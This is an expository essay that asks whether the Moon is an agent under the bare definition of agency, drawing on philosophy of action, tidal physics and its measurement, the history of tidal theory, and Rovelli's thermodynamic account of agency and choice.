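# Agency as the bare capacity to act on an environment: is the Moon an agent?

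## Agency as the bare capacity to act, and the Moon as a test case

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. People are the standard example, but biologists also speak of bacteria as agents, and economists speak of firms. They disagree about how much a thing needs in the way of goals or a mind before the word fits. On the broadest definition it needs neither: an agent is anything with the capacity to act on its environment. Call this the bare definition. The Moon is a convenient test of it, because the Moon plainly does something to the Earth (its gravity raises the tides) and, as far as anyone can tell, wants nothing and feels nothing. The argument takes three lines:

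1. An agent is anything that can act on its environment.
2. The Moon acts on the oceans.
3. So the Moon is an agent.

No known author has argued that the Moon in particular is an agent, though some philosophers seriously call cyanide one. The argument is valid as long as "act" means the same thing in the definition of agency and in the claim that the Moon acts on the oceans. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion therefore has to reject the definition or the claim, or else explain why the conclusion isn't so bad.

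The simplest response is to give up the definition of agency as the bare capacity to act. In *Agency*, Weissman grants that fire and wind control things, and even speaks of their "actions". But he thinks they lack intention, inhibition, and credit or blame, all of which he takes agency to imply. So on his usage a thing can act without being an agent, and presumably this is true of the Moon as well as the wind.

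A critic can also accept the bare definition but deny that the Moon acts, by holding that acting takes more than causing an effect. Markus Schlosser opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* with something very close to this definition. Donald Davidson, whose work set the standard view in the field, tied action to intention. A milder version of the objection doesn't require intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not. If that is right, the Moon causes the tides roughly as the fire burns the log, which falls short of acting.

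One can also accept that the Moon is an agent and call this conclusion harmless. The philosopher John Hyman comes closest to this view. *On Action and Integration* (2025), a critical paper about his theory, describes an action as the causing of a change by an agent, and an agent as anything with an active power to bring about some kind of change. Philosophers call such a capacity a causal power. Cyanide is a toxic agent because it has the power to harm living things, and a virus is an infectious agent because it has the power to cause sickness. The Moon easily meets this standard, but meeting it doesn't imply having purposes or feelings. Supporters see it as an advantage that the theory treats human action as one case of something found throughout nature. Maria Alvarez and Judith Jarvis Thomson have defended the idea that acting is causing a change, while David-Hillel Ruben and Jennifer Hornsby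 have criticised it.

Rejecting the definition and denying that the Moon acts both imply that the Moon is not an agent, and the difference between them is mostly terminological. Weissman includes the requirement the Moon fails to meet in the meaning of "agent", while Davidson includes it in the meaning of "act". The more interesting problem is what that requirement is, and whether meeting it makes any real difference to how a thing behaves.

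### The broad and narrow senses of "agency"

Schlosser recognises both usages. In what he calls a very broad sense, things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations, so agents and patients (the things that undergo the change) are virtually everywhere. When a fire burns a log, the fire is the agent and the log is the patient. When the tide rises, the Moon is the agent and the ocean is the patient. A thing's role depends on the interaction, so the Moon is the patient when the Earth pulls on it.

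In the broad sense of agency, the Moon is active because it causes a change in the water, even though it seems just to hang there. *On Action and Integration* takes up Hyman's distinction between passivity, which is the converse of activity, and inactivity, which is only its absence. A person is passive when a drop of acid burns her skin. When her bone marrow makes blood cells, she is inactive in that process, because she isn't making them herself and nothing else is acting on her. So even if the Moon were inactive, that would not make it the patient of the tides.

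Philosophers usually use "agency" in a much narrower sense, to mean the performance of intentional actions. Schlosser traces this sense back to Aristotle and Hume, and in recent philosophy to Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe. The broad sense also has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* cite the Oxford English Dictionary, whose earliest English example of "agent" comes from an alchemical treatise of 1471 and means "a force capable of acting on matter". That meaning fits the first line of the argument. Old usage can't settle what agency is, but it does show that the bare definition isn't just a trick.

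The word "agency" also became popular among philosophers fairly recently. Schlosser searched an index of philosophy publications and found 75 titles with "agency" from 1960 to 1989, compared with 678 with "action". From 1990 to early 2014, the counts were 597 and 1,230. He attributes some of this interest to resistance to the idea that all agency is intentional action.

The three-line argument moves from "The Moon is the agent of the tide," which describes the Moon's role in one interaction, to "The Moon is an agent," which sounds like a description of what sort of thing the Moon is, as if it belonged with cats and people. The broad sense of agency makes this shift easy to miss. The step is valid under the bare definition, since whatever plays the role must have the capacity to play it. But it adds almost nothing, because nearly every physical object has some such capacity.

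### What stricter definitions add

Most other definitions of agency add further conditions to causal influence, which means making a difference to what happens in something else, for whatever reason.

Definitions of agency commonly add that the activity must have an internal source. In Fred Dretske's example, the immediate cause of a captive rat's paw movement is inside the rat when the rat moves its paw towards a lever, and outside it when a scientist moves the paw. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues include a related condition, interactional asymmetry, among their three conditions for agency. It requires the system, not its environment, to be the source of the activity between them.

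Purposive agency also requires that the action be directed at a goal, whether or not anything represents or feels that goal. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets this requirement. Intentional agency requires an intention or a reason, and therefore mental states. Some people would also require consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the thing that acts.

Here is a rough, provisional placing of seven things on this ladder.

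| | Causal influence | Internal source | Goal | Intention | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Moon | yes | disputed | no | no | no |
| Hurricane | yes | yes | disputed | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | disputed | no | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Spider | yes | yes | yes | disputed | disputed |
| Person | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

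The Moon's entry under "internal source" is debatable. The pull on the oceans comes from the Moon's own mass, but the Moon doesn't start, stop or adjust it. The Earth also pulls back just as hard, so it's hard to see why the Moon rather than the pair should count as the source.

A hurricane has a better claim to agency. It runs on heat from warm seawater, and its winds speed up the evaporation that feeds it. It is much less clear that keeping itself going in this way amounts to a goal, since a hurricane does nothing to avoid land, where it dies out. The thermostat obviously has a target temperature, but somebody else chose it. According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre told a symposium that agency means pursuing one's own ends in light of what the environment allows. He was talking about AI systems, whose goals also come from outside, but a thermostat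 would fail his test for the same reason.

The dispute over the spider is about intention. Hyman suggests treating web-spinning as the act of the whole spider because it depends on the spider's senses and motor system working together, and he does not appeal to intention. Buckareff (2016), in a review of Hyman's book *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, suspects that this is too quick, because something in the spider might function as an intention even if the spider doesn't represent it as one. Buckareff also doubts Hyman's claim that murmuring in one's sleep is an action.

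The column for intention is based on the realist view that a thing has intentions only if it has the right internal states. Daniel Dennett would reconsider several of its entries, since he thinks it appropriate to attribute mental states to a thing wherever this helps to predict what it will do. Attributing them to the Moon probably wouldn't help much, because astronomers already predict its orbit well from gravity.

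The requirements don't always stack in the order the ladder suggests. Hornsby (1998), in *Agents' experience and knowledge*, raises the possibility that all conscious creatures who do things share a certain kind of experience, whether or not they are rational agents who act intentionally. That would allow consciousness without intentional agency. The source of a thing's goals can also lie outside it. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, distinguish goal-directedness from self-directedness, and hold that a thing's goal-directedness arises from "fields", larger external structures that steer what lies within them. For them, a thing's degree of agency depends on how many such structures it has inside it and how deeply nested they are. The table's "yes" and "no" therefore sometimes mean "a lot" and "hardly any".

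### Moral agency and welfare

Calling the Moon an agent can mislead, because people read more into the word than a bare capacity to act. O'Brien points out in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents we think about are usually also persons or moral agents, and that we tend to notice the features that make them so.

A moral agent is something that can be responsible for what it does, so that praise and blame make sense. This takes more than causing harm, and probably more than having a goal. If an unusually high tide floods a street, the Moon is one of the causes, but blaming it makes no sense. Most people wouldn't blame a cat for killing a bird, even though the cat has a goal.

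Having a welfare is different again. Things can go well or badly for a newborn baby, even though the baby isn't responsible for anything. Philosophers call such a being a moral patient. This is a different sense of "patient" from the one above, in which the log is the fire's patient even though nobody thinks burning is bad for the log.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, connects these questions to different levels of agency. In Facal's summary, minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them in light of reasons. Sebo links moral status and responsibility more closely to the intentional and rational levels. The Moon doesn't reach even the minimal level, so the three-line argument has no implications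 for how anyone ought to treat it.

Whether a moral agent must be conscious is disputed. At the same symposium, Patricia Gautrin contrasted the view that it must be with a functionalist view, on which moral agency depends on the capacity to weigh alternatives and make decisions in situations that matter morally. The Moon is not a moral agent on either view.

### What a good definition should do

A definition of agency ought to count people and cats as agents, and most readers will want it to exclude a falling stone. This standard isn't neutral, though, since Hyman would not regard the stone as a counterexample. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains that philosophers have started from the model of human intentional action, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler.

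A concept of agency should also mark a difference that explains something. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) looks for one "super-explanatory" property and identifies it as the ability to model what the outcomes of one's actions would be. This excludes the Moon, and very likely the bacterium too. Some biologists and philosophers doubt that agency explains much even in living things. *Biological agency*, a critique subtitled "a concept without a research program", rejects the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of biology risks crediting every organism with a hidden self-awareness. These doubts apply even more strongly to the Moon than to bacteria.

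Finally, a definition shouldn't turn every object into an agent by accident. Hyman deliberately counts cyanide as an agent, and has reasons for doing so. But someone trying to define purpose might say that a thing has a goal if it tends to end up in the same state from many starting points. That definition would unintentionally give a marble in a bowl a goal, so it would need revising.

By these standards, the bare definition describes a role in an interaction fairly well but defines a kind of thing poorly, because it excludes almost nothing. Physical measurement and theory bear on what the Moon does and whether it is the source of that action. Studies of language and psychological experiments bear on when people call something an agent. Philosophical arguments, biological criteria and formal tests bear on whether there is a real boundary between causal influence and purpose that this usage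 could follow.

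## What the Moon does to the Earth and what the Earth does in return

The Moon raises tides on the Earth because it pulls on some parts of it harder than others. Gravity weakens with distance, so the Moon pulls the near side of the Earth slightly harder than the centre, and the centre slightly harder than the far side. Tidal forcing is the stretching that this difference produces. If the Moon pulled equally hard everywhere, the rock and the water would accelerate towards it together, and the sea would stay level.

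### How strong the stretching is

Under Newton's law of gravitation, a body of mass M gives anything at distance d an acceleration of GM/d² towards it, where G is the gravitational constant. Let M be the Moon's mass, d the distance between the centres of the Moon and the Earth, and r the Earth's radius. The acceleration towards the Moon is then GM/d² at the Earth's centre and GM/(d − r)² at the point directly below the Moon. The Earth as a whole moves with the acceleration at its centre, so that is the part to subtract. What remains is the extra acceleration of the near side relative to the planet:

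GM/(d − r)² − GM/d² = GMr(2d − r) / [d²(d − r)²]

The Earth's radius is only about a sixtieth of the distance to the Moon, so 2d − r is almost exactly 2d, and d − r is almost exactly d. The expression then simplifies to:

2GMr/d³

The Moon's mass is 7.35 × 10²² kg, the Earth's radius is 6.37 × 10⁶ m, and the distance between them is 3.84 × 10⁸ m. These values give a tidal acceleration of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ m/s², roughly a nine-millionth of the Earth's own gravity at its surface. This is far too weak to lift the sea off its bed, but the tidal force also pulls sideways over most of the globe, and this raises tides because water flows easily along the surface.

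The same subtraction explains why there are two bulges. On the far side, the Moon pulls the water less than it pulls the Earth's centre, so the planet accelerates away from the water there. This produces a second outward stretch, almost as strong as the first (1.07 against 1.13 × 10⁻⁶ m/s² with the small terms included). On the ring halfway between, the tidal pull is inward and about half as strong. As the Earth turns, a beach passes through both bulges, so most coasts have two high tides a day.

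Tidal force decreases with the cube of distance, which is why the Sun has a weaker tidal effect on the Earth than the Moon does. The Sun pulls the Earth about 180 times harder than the Moon does, but it is so far away that its pull hardly varies across the Earth.

| Pulling body | Stretched body | Pull at the centre (m/s²) | Stretching at the near side (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Earth | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
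| Sun | Earth | 5.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Earth | Moon | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 24 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Sun's tidal effect is a little under half of the Moon's, and the timing of the tides fits this. Woodworth (2024) notes in *Associating the Moon and the tide* that the largest component of the tide on most if not all coastlines has a period of 12 hours 25 minutes, which is half a lunar day rather than half a solar day.

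Even the size of the Moon's effect depends partly on what it acts on, because the formula also contains r, the radius of the body that the Moon stretches. A smaller Earth at the same distance would have smaller tides, and the Moon raises no noticeable tide in a bathtub.

### Why real tides don't look like two bulges

If a deep ocean covered the whole Earth and had time to settle, the water directly under the Moon would stand only about a third of a metre above its usual level. At the head of the Bay of Fundy in Canada, high water can be more than 15 metres above low water, while some other coasts have almost no tide.

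The ocean's tidal bulge can't stay directly under the Moon, partly because long waves travel too slowly. According to the lecture notes *Tides, and a little about the energetics of ocean turbulence*, the point directly below the Moon moves westward across the surface at about 450 metres per second. A long wave in water of depth H travels at √(gH), where g is the acceleration of gravity at the surface, or about 200 metres per second in an ocean 4,000 metres deep. Continents also block the bulge's path. The water instead sloshes around its basins, and it piles up wherever the shape of a basin or bay gives the water a natural period close to that of the tidal forcing. In the Gulf of Tonkin, high tide comes only once a day, an oddity that Edmond Halley studied and Newton tried to explain.

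*Beyond the Tidal Bulge* argues, against the textbook picture, that there is no tidal bulge. That is a fair description of the water. But the combined gravity of all the displaced water and rock is still like that of a pair of bulges that don't quite point at the Moon, and this combined gravity is what matters for the two bodies' motion.

### Where the energy comes from

The Earth turns once a day, while the Moon takes 27.3 days to go round it. Friction delays the tide, and in the meantime the Earth's rotation carries the raised water and rock forward, so the nearer bulge sits slightly ahead of the Moon. The Moon pulls back on this bulge, and the resulting torque (a turning force) slows the Earth's rotation.

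The Earth's tidal bulges also pull on the Moon. The nearer bulge leads the Moon and pulls it forward, while the farther one trails and pulls it back less strongly. The net forward pull adds energy to the Moon's orbit, so the Moon moves outward and ends up traveling more slowly, because higher orbits are slower. The orbit gains the angular momentum that the Earth's spin loses.

Energy works out differently, and it is here that people often misdescribe the Moon's part. If the torque is N, the Earth rotates at rate Ω, and the Moon goes round at rate n, then:

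- the Earth's rotation loses energy at the rate NΩ;
- the Moon's orbit gains energy at the rate Nn;
- the rest, N(Ω − n), turns into heat.

Since the Earth's spin rate Ω is about 27 times the Moon's orbital rate n, only about one part in 27 of the energy lost from the Earth's rotation reaches the Moon's orbit. Friction turns the rest into heat, most of it in the sea. Science Questions with Surprising Answers (2024), a physics website from West Texas A&M University, compares the water rubbing against the land and against other water to a box sliding across a floor.

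Through the tides, the Moon gains energy and some energy is lost as heat, and the Earth supplies both. NASA's *Dissipation of Tidal Energy* gets the direction of the transfer backwards when it opens by saying that the Moon's gravity "imparts tremendous energy to the Earth". The phrase is natural shorthand, since without the Moon there would be no lunar tide to dissipate energy.

Immanuel Kant argued in a 1754 prize essay that tidal friction slows the Earth, before anyone had measured the effect. The website Tide and Time describes his reasoning as wrong in detail but right in its main idea, and credits George Darwin, a son of Charles, with reconciling much of the theory with observation in the late 19th century.

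### Measuring the exchange

Astronomers measure the Moon's retreat by timing light. The Apollo 11 astronauts left a panel of 100 small reflectors on the Moon in 1969, and there are now five such arrays. An observatory fires a short laser pulse at one of them and records how long the light takes to return, about two and a half seconds. The measurement is difficult because the light spreads out. *On the Relation of the Lunar Recession and the Length-of-the-Day* (2021) reports that the beam is about 7 kilometres across when it reaches the Moon, and that the returning light covers a spot 20 kilometres wide. Observatories collected 20,138 of these measurements between March 1970 and September 2015.

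Williams and Boggs (2016), in *Secular tidal changes in lunar orbit and Earth rotation*, use the laser data to calculate that the Moon is receding by 38.30 ± 0.08 millimetres a year. The rate can be measured this precisely, even though the Moon's distance varies by tens of thousands of kilometres every month, partly because the Moon slows as its orbit widens. Over fifty years, the recession adds less than two metres to the Moon's average distance, but the slowing leaves the Moon about six kilometres behind where it would otherwise have been, which is much easier to detect.

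The effect on the day is harder to isolate. Williams and Boggs calculate that tides lengthen the day by 2.395 milliseconds per century. Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk (2016), in *Measurement of the Earth's rotation*, measured the actual lengthening using records of eclipses going back to 720 BC. Babylonian astronomers timed many of these eclipses, probably with water clocks, and recorded the results on clay tablets. Tiny changes in the length of the day add up over the centuries. If tidal friction had been the only influence, a clock based on the Earth's rotation and a perfectly steady clock would disagree by more than seven hours about the time of an eclipse in the eighth century BC. The track of a total solar eclipse is narrow, so even an untimed report of totality at a known city usually fixes how far the Earth had turned to within a few minutes. For later centuries they used the times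 at which the Moon passed in front of stars, and they checked the most recent decades against atomic clocks.

The day has lengthened by a measured average of 1.8 milliseconds per century, noticeably less than tides alone would produce, so something else must be speeding up the Earth's rotation slightly. A leading explanation is that land once under heavy ice sheets is still rising. This makes the Earth rounder, and it spins faster, much as a skater does when she draws in her arms. Satellites and lunar ranging measure the tidal braking separately, so the discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on it, but the length of the day is a poor direct gauge of the Moon's effect.

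The Moon's recession of 38.3 millimetres a year, put into the energy balance above, gives about 0.12 terawatts going into the Moon's orbit and about 3.2 terawatts into heat (a terawatt is a million million watts). Satellites provide a separate check. Richard Ray and Gary Egbert used six years of sea-height measurements from the TOPEX/Poseidon satellite to map where the tide loses energy. According to NASA, they found that about 1 terawatt, or 25 to 30 percent of the total, dissipates in the deep ocean. That implies a total of between 3.3 and 4 terawatts, about as expected once the Sun's tides are included.

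The solid Earth dissipates little tidal energy. In *Constraints on energy dissipation in the earth's body tide*, Ray, Eanes and Lemoine combined sea-height data with gravity measurements from the satellite Lageos and found that the main lunar tide in the rock lags the Moon's pull by about 25 seconds. They infer that the solid tide dissipates at least 110 gigawatts, about 5 percent of what the ocean tides dissipate.

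These rates change over time and depend on the Earth as well as the Moon. Running today's recession backwards with a simple model of the tides makes the Moon and the Earth nearly collide less than 1.6 billion years ago, although the Moon is more than 4 billion years old. *The Resonant Tidal Evolution of the Earth-Moon Distance* (2022) resolves the conflict with a model in which the oceans pass through several resonances, periods when their natural rhythm matches the rhythm of the tidal pull and friction rises sharply. Today's friction is unusually high. The speed at which the Moon recedes therefore depends heavily on the depth and shape of the Earth's oceans and on how fast the Earth spins.

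### The Earth's effect on the Moon

The Earth also stretches the Moon, and much more strongly. The Earth has 81 times the Moon's mass, so although the Moon's smaller diameter weakens the effect, the tidal forcing at its surface is about 22 times what the Moon produces on Earth. The Moon has no sea, but this forcing flexes its rock.

The Moon probably once rotated faster. Scientific American's *How Tides Move Heaven and Earth* explains that the Earth raised bulges in the Moon and pulled back on them, which slowed the Moon's rotation until it took exactly as long as one orbit. The bulges then lined up with the Earth and the slowing stopped. This state, called tidal locking, is why people on Earth always see the same face of the Moon. All the large moons in the solar system are locked to their planets. The Earth would eventually lock to the Moon as well, but that would take many billions of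 years, and the Sun will probably become a red giant and swallow both first.

A locked body also tends to stay locked. If a meteorite made the Moon spin slightly too fast, its bulges would run ahead of the line to the Earth, and the Earth's pull on them would slow the spin. If the impact made the Moon spin slightly too slowly, the bulges would fall behind and the Earth's pull would speed it up.

The Moon also has a permanent elongation frozen into its rock, and this works like a spring. If the Moon's long axis tilts away from the Earth by a small angle θ in the plane of its orbit, the Earth pulls harder on the nearer end and turns it back. Leaving friction aside, the angle changes according to:

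θ″ = −3n²kθ

Here θ″ is the acceleration of the angle, n is the orbital rate as before, and k (about 0.00023) measures how lopsided the Moon's mass is around its axis of rotation. This is the equation of a pendulum making small swings. The Moon overshoots and swings back, and each full swing would take just under three years. Friction inside the Moon gradually drains energy from the swings until the long axis points at the Earth again.

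A hard enough blow would set the Moon rotating freely, and tidal braking would have to slow it again. It might then settle with its present far side facing the Earth, because the Earth's gravity holds the Moon almost equally well with either end of its long axis pointing inward. Returning to the same state after a smaller disturbance looks a little like pursuing a goal, but whether it counts as goal-directed depends on the test of purpose used.

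### Which of the two is the agent?

The Moon and the Earth pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, as Newton's third law requires. Each force has magnitude GMm/d², where m is the Earth's mass. Swapping the two masses leaves the formula unchanged, so it does not distinguish the body that acts from the body that is acted upon.

Criteria other than force don't favour the Moon either. If the agent is the body that produces the larger effect, it is the Earth, which has stopped the Moon's independent rotation while the Moon has only slowed the Earth's. If the agent is the source of the energy, it is again the Earth. If the agent is whatever the outcome depends on, both qualify. Without the Moon there would be no lunar tide, and if the Earth always kept the same face towards the Moon, the tidal bulge would stay almost fixed in one place and there would be hardly any daily rise and fall.

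Interactional asymmetry requires an agent to be the source of the activity, and the energy budget also makes it considerably harder to treat the Moon as that source. The Moon does not power the tide, and it is not the only thing that sets the tide's daily rhythm.

A defender of the broad sense of agency can reasonably reply that which body is the agent depends on which change is being described. The Moon is the agent in raising the sea, and the Earth is the agent in slowing the Moon's rotation. The forces between them are equal and opposite, but that doesn't undermine this reply, just as the ground's push on a walker's feet doesn't show that she isn't walking.

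I think this reply partly works, but it depends on first choosing which change to talk about, and the equations don't determine that choice. People live beside the sea, so they say that the Moon moves it. The physicist Carlo Rovelli goes further and holds that the agent is simply where a description starts.

A drawback of this reply is that it makes every body with mass an agent under the bare definition, because every such body attracts every other. A one-kilogram stone falling off a cliff pulls the Earth upward as hard as the Earth pulls it down, and gives the planet an acceleration of about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁴ m/s². Nobody could detect this, but the bare definition sets no minimum effect. The Moon qualifies as an agent for the same reason as the stone, although its effect, which includes the tides, is much larger.

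### Kepler, Galileo and Newton on the Moon and the sea

Scholars took a long time to agree that the Moon acts on the sea, although people who lived by the coast had always had good reason to think so. Woodworth mentions a table of tidal bores (waves that run up a river with the incoming tide) on the Qiantang River in China from around the year 1000, and an English tide table of the early 13th century that was a modified lunar calendar. These tables show that their makers knew the tide followed the Moon, though they didn't need to know why.

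In *Astronomia nova* (1609), Johannes Kepler wrote that the Moon attracts the waters of the Earth. He treated attraction as mutual and wrote that two stones alone in space would come together, each moving a distance in proportion to the bulk of the other. He thought the Earth and the Moon would do the same if an "animate force" (something like a soul) or something equivalent did not keep them in their orbits.

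Galileo rejected the idea that the Moon causes the tides. In his *Dialogue* of 1632 he was surprised that Kepler, of all people, had accepted the Moon's dominion over the waters, which Galileo classed with occult properties. He wanted a mechanical cause, and he based one on the way water sloshes in a barge that speeds up or slows down. The Earth spins while it travels round the Sun, so each place on its surface moves faster when the two motions point the same way and slower when they oppose each other. Galileo thought these changes in speed would make the seas slosh too. Woodworth points out that the theory predicts one high tide per solar day, but there are about two per lunar day, and Kepler had told Galileo so. Galileo's distrust of unexplained influences was reasonable, but it led him to dismiss a cause that the timing of the tides plainly supported.

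Newton's *Principia* of 1687 gave the first theory of the tides that others could test and build on. It explained why tides are larger when the Sun and Moon line up with the Earth, and larger still when the Moon is also at its closest. But Woodworth says the theory took at least another half century to be widely accepted.

Part of the resistance was to the idea of attraction itself, and Newton shared some of the discomfort. In a 1693 letter to the theologian Richard Bentley, he called it absurd to suppose that one body could act on another across empty space with nothing to carry the action. He wrote that gravity must be caused by "an agent acting constantly according to certain laws", and left his readers to decide whether this agent was material or immaterial. He was using "agent" in its old sense, for whatever does the acting. In that sense, the Moon might not be the agent of the tide,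 because the agent would be whatever carries the Moon's pull to the Earth.

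## Agency in theoretical physics

Newton's law of gravitation treats the Moon and the Earth alike, so the forces alone don't determine which one is the agent. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) writes that any physical system that acts on another and affects it can be called an agent in a wide sense, which is very nearly the bare definition. He argues that a system becomes the agent in a particular description when we choose to take its behaviour as given and ignore whatever caused it.

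His example is a gas that warms when compressed. A person can compress it by pushing a piston, and the wind can compress a mass of air by driving it down a mountainside. The person acts for a reason, while the wind is driven by a weather system, but a physicist studying only what happens to the gas can ignore this difference. For the purposes of that study, the person and the wind are agents in exactly the same sense.

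Physicists can choose whether to mention an agent when they state a law. "If someone compresses the gas, it warms up" can become "whenever the gas undergoes this kind of compression, it warms up". Conversely, they can add an agent to any law that has an "if". Calling the wind an agent therefore tells us little about the wind and mainly shows where the physicist stopped asking for causes.

### Five kinds of agent

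People usually mean more by "agent" than something that can act on its environment. Rovelli distinguishes five overlapping uses of the word, based on why the agent behaves as it does. The table below adds the radioactive atom and the last column to his scheme.

| Kind | Why it behaves as it does | Example | Is the Moon one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | the description ignores the reasons | a meteorite hitting the Moon | yes, in a model of the oceans |
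| Internal | complex inner workings that we could reconstruct | a computer controlling a door | no |
| Random | laws that are genuinely probabilistic | a radioactive atom | no |
| Independent | inner workings too complex for us to reconstruct | a man deciding whether to open a door | no |
| Supernatural | no physical law, even a probabilistic one | none known | no |

Rovelli mentions supernatural agents only to set them aside, since they would contradict physics as we know it.

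The Moon is an external agent in an ordinary model of the tides. The model takes the Moon's position at each hour as an input and calculates how the water moves, but it doesn't explain the Moon's position. A model of the Earth and the Moon together also explains the Moon's motion, including how the tidal bulges pull the Moon forward and widen its orbit. The Moon is not an external agent in this larger model, although nothing about the Moon itself has changed. If the larger model takes the Sun's pull as an input, the Sun is the external agent instead. External agency is therefore frame-dependent, meaning that whether a thing has it depends on the choice of boundary, variables or goals.

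The Moon doesn't fit the other kinds of agent well. Its orbit depends mostly on the gravity of the Earth and the Sun, and hardly at all on complicated processes inside it, so it isn't much like the computer. It also isn't an independent agent, because astronomers can predict its position many years ahead.

A hurricane has a better claim than the Moon to being an independent agent by this standard, because its path depends partly on internal turbulence that forecasters can't follow in detail for very long. But then the distinction between internal and independent agents depends on how good the forecasters are, so a better computer could change which kind of agent a storm counts as, even if the storm itself stayed the same.

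### Why agents affect the future

The Moon can affect tomorrow's tide but not yesterday's. The basic laws of mechanics and gravity work equally well in both directions of time, so they can't explain this difference.

Rovelli starts with two balls that collide without losing any energy. We naturally say that the first ball changed the second ball's later velocity, because if we hold the past fixed and remove the collision, that velocity is different. The laws of physics also allow us to hold the future fixed and remove the collision, and then the second ball's *earlier* velocity is different. Rovelli thinks the direction of causation in this case comes from the people describing the collision, who remember the past and can influence only the future.

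That still leaves a difference to explain, because people really can influence the future but not the past. The only source Rovelli can find for this difference is the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's large-scale state, tends to increase, and it was very low in the distant past.

Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, shows how this works with a stone that falls into a pond. If the stone had never fallen and the pond's past were the same, the water would stay calm. If the pond's future were the same instead, waves would have to spread out from a spot where nothing landed. Mechanics permits this, but the water would already have to be moving in exactly the right way, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. The stone arrives with far more energy than a water molecule has on average, and the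 waves are a step in how that energy spreads out. If the stone had only about as much energy as a water molecule, it would have no detectable effect.

The lunar tide gets its direction in time the same way. Without friction, a film of the Moon and the sea would obey the laws of physics whether it ran forwards or backwards, and the Moon would affect the future only in the sense in which the first ball does. With friction, the backwards film would show heat in the sea turning into currents, the currents speeding up the Earth's rotation, and the Moon drifting inwards, which nobody expects to see. The tide's past therefore differs from its future mostly because of friction in the Earth's oceans.

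Rovelli holds that causes and effects don't appear in the most basic laws of physics. They belong to a large-scale description of the world, as cats do. On this view the Moon still causes the tides, but the causal influence in the bare definition of agency is less basic than it looks.

### A hot system that chooses

External agency may be just a way of talking, but independent agency needs a physical explanation. An independent agent can take any of several courses even though its past, seen from outside, is the same in each case. This is compatible with determinism, because the hidden microscopic details can differ. An onlooker who sees which of N courses the agent takes gains log₂ N bits of information, and Rovelli asks where that information comes from.

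Rovelli answers by adapting the model of memory from his *Memory and entropy* (2020), in which heavy balls fly around a room where pendulums hang almost still. When a ball hits a pendulum, the pendulum swings for a while, and this motion is a record of the collision. The fast balls count as hot and the pendulums as cold. In the case of memory, the hot system is the environment and the cold system keeps the record, while in the case of agency, the hot system is the agent and the cold system is the world on which it leaves a mark. A crater on the Moon fits both descriptions, since it is the meteorite's effect on the Moon and also the Moon's record of the meteorite.

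In the agency model, the agent has temperature T₁ and heat capacity C, which is the energy needed to warm it by one degree. The world is colder, at temperature T₂, and has N parts. About once every t seconds, the agent touches one part at random and usually passes it a little heat. That part stays warmer than the rest briefly, until the heat spreads out before the next contact. A campfire that occasionally spits an ember onto one of N patches of wet grass behaves similarly.

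Let τ be the time the agent takes to cool, which is much longer than t. Each contact then lowers the agent's temperature by a fraction t/τ, so the heat it passes on is:

Q = CT₁t/τ

Losing this heat lowers the agent's entropy by Q/T₁. Gaining it raises the world's entropy by Q/T₂, which is a larger amount because the world is colder. Total entropy therefore rises by:

ΔS = Q/T₂ − Q/T₁ = (t/τ) × C(T₁ − T₂)/T₂

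The contact also picks out one part from N, which produces log₂ N bits. One bit corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), so the whole selection corresponds to k ln N. Rovelli argues that the rise in entropy has to pay for this information. That requires k ln N < ΔS, or:

ln N < (t/τ) × C(T₁ − T₂)/(kT₂)

If the agent and the world have the same temperature, the right-hand side is zero and no choice is possible. For the smallest real choice, N = 2, the condition becomes:

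C(T₁ − T₂) > (τ/t) × kT₂ ln 2

The left-hand side is the agent's excess thermal energy. If the world is at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, kT₂ ln 2 is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the agent takes a thousand times longer to cool than it waits between contacts, its excess energy has to be more than 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

The minimum heat needed in a single contact depends on the agent's temperature. It is 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 600 K and 8.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 310 K, roughly the temperature of a human body. More heat is needed at 310 K because heat that moves between similar temperatures produces little entropy, but even this amount is less than the energy of one photon of green light.

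The 2020 derivation compares bits directly with entropy in units of k, leaving out the factor ln 2 used here. It also assumes that the agent cools in proportion to its own temperature, whereas real bodies cool roughly in proportion to how much hotter they are than their surroundings. This assumption makes little difference for a very hot agent, but for one only slightly warmer than the world, the bound on N should be stricter and depend on the square of the temperature difference, as it does in the memory paper. The minimum heat per contact doesn't depend on how the agent cools.

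Rovelli (2023) concludes in *The thermodynamic cost of choosing* that a choice between two alternatives at temperature T dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. He uses the example of a fast particle in a box with two small windows and a pendulum at each. The particle's exact position is unknown, so nobody can predict which pendulum it will hit first.

According to Rovelli, a choice requires dissipation to make its result last, even though narrowing two possibilities to one might seem to lower entropy. Without dissipation, a random fluctuation could undo the choice as easily as it produced it. For example, the result of a coin toss is fixed only once the coin has landed and lost its energy.

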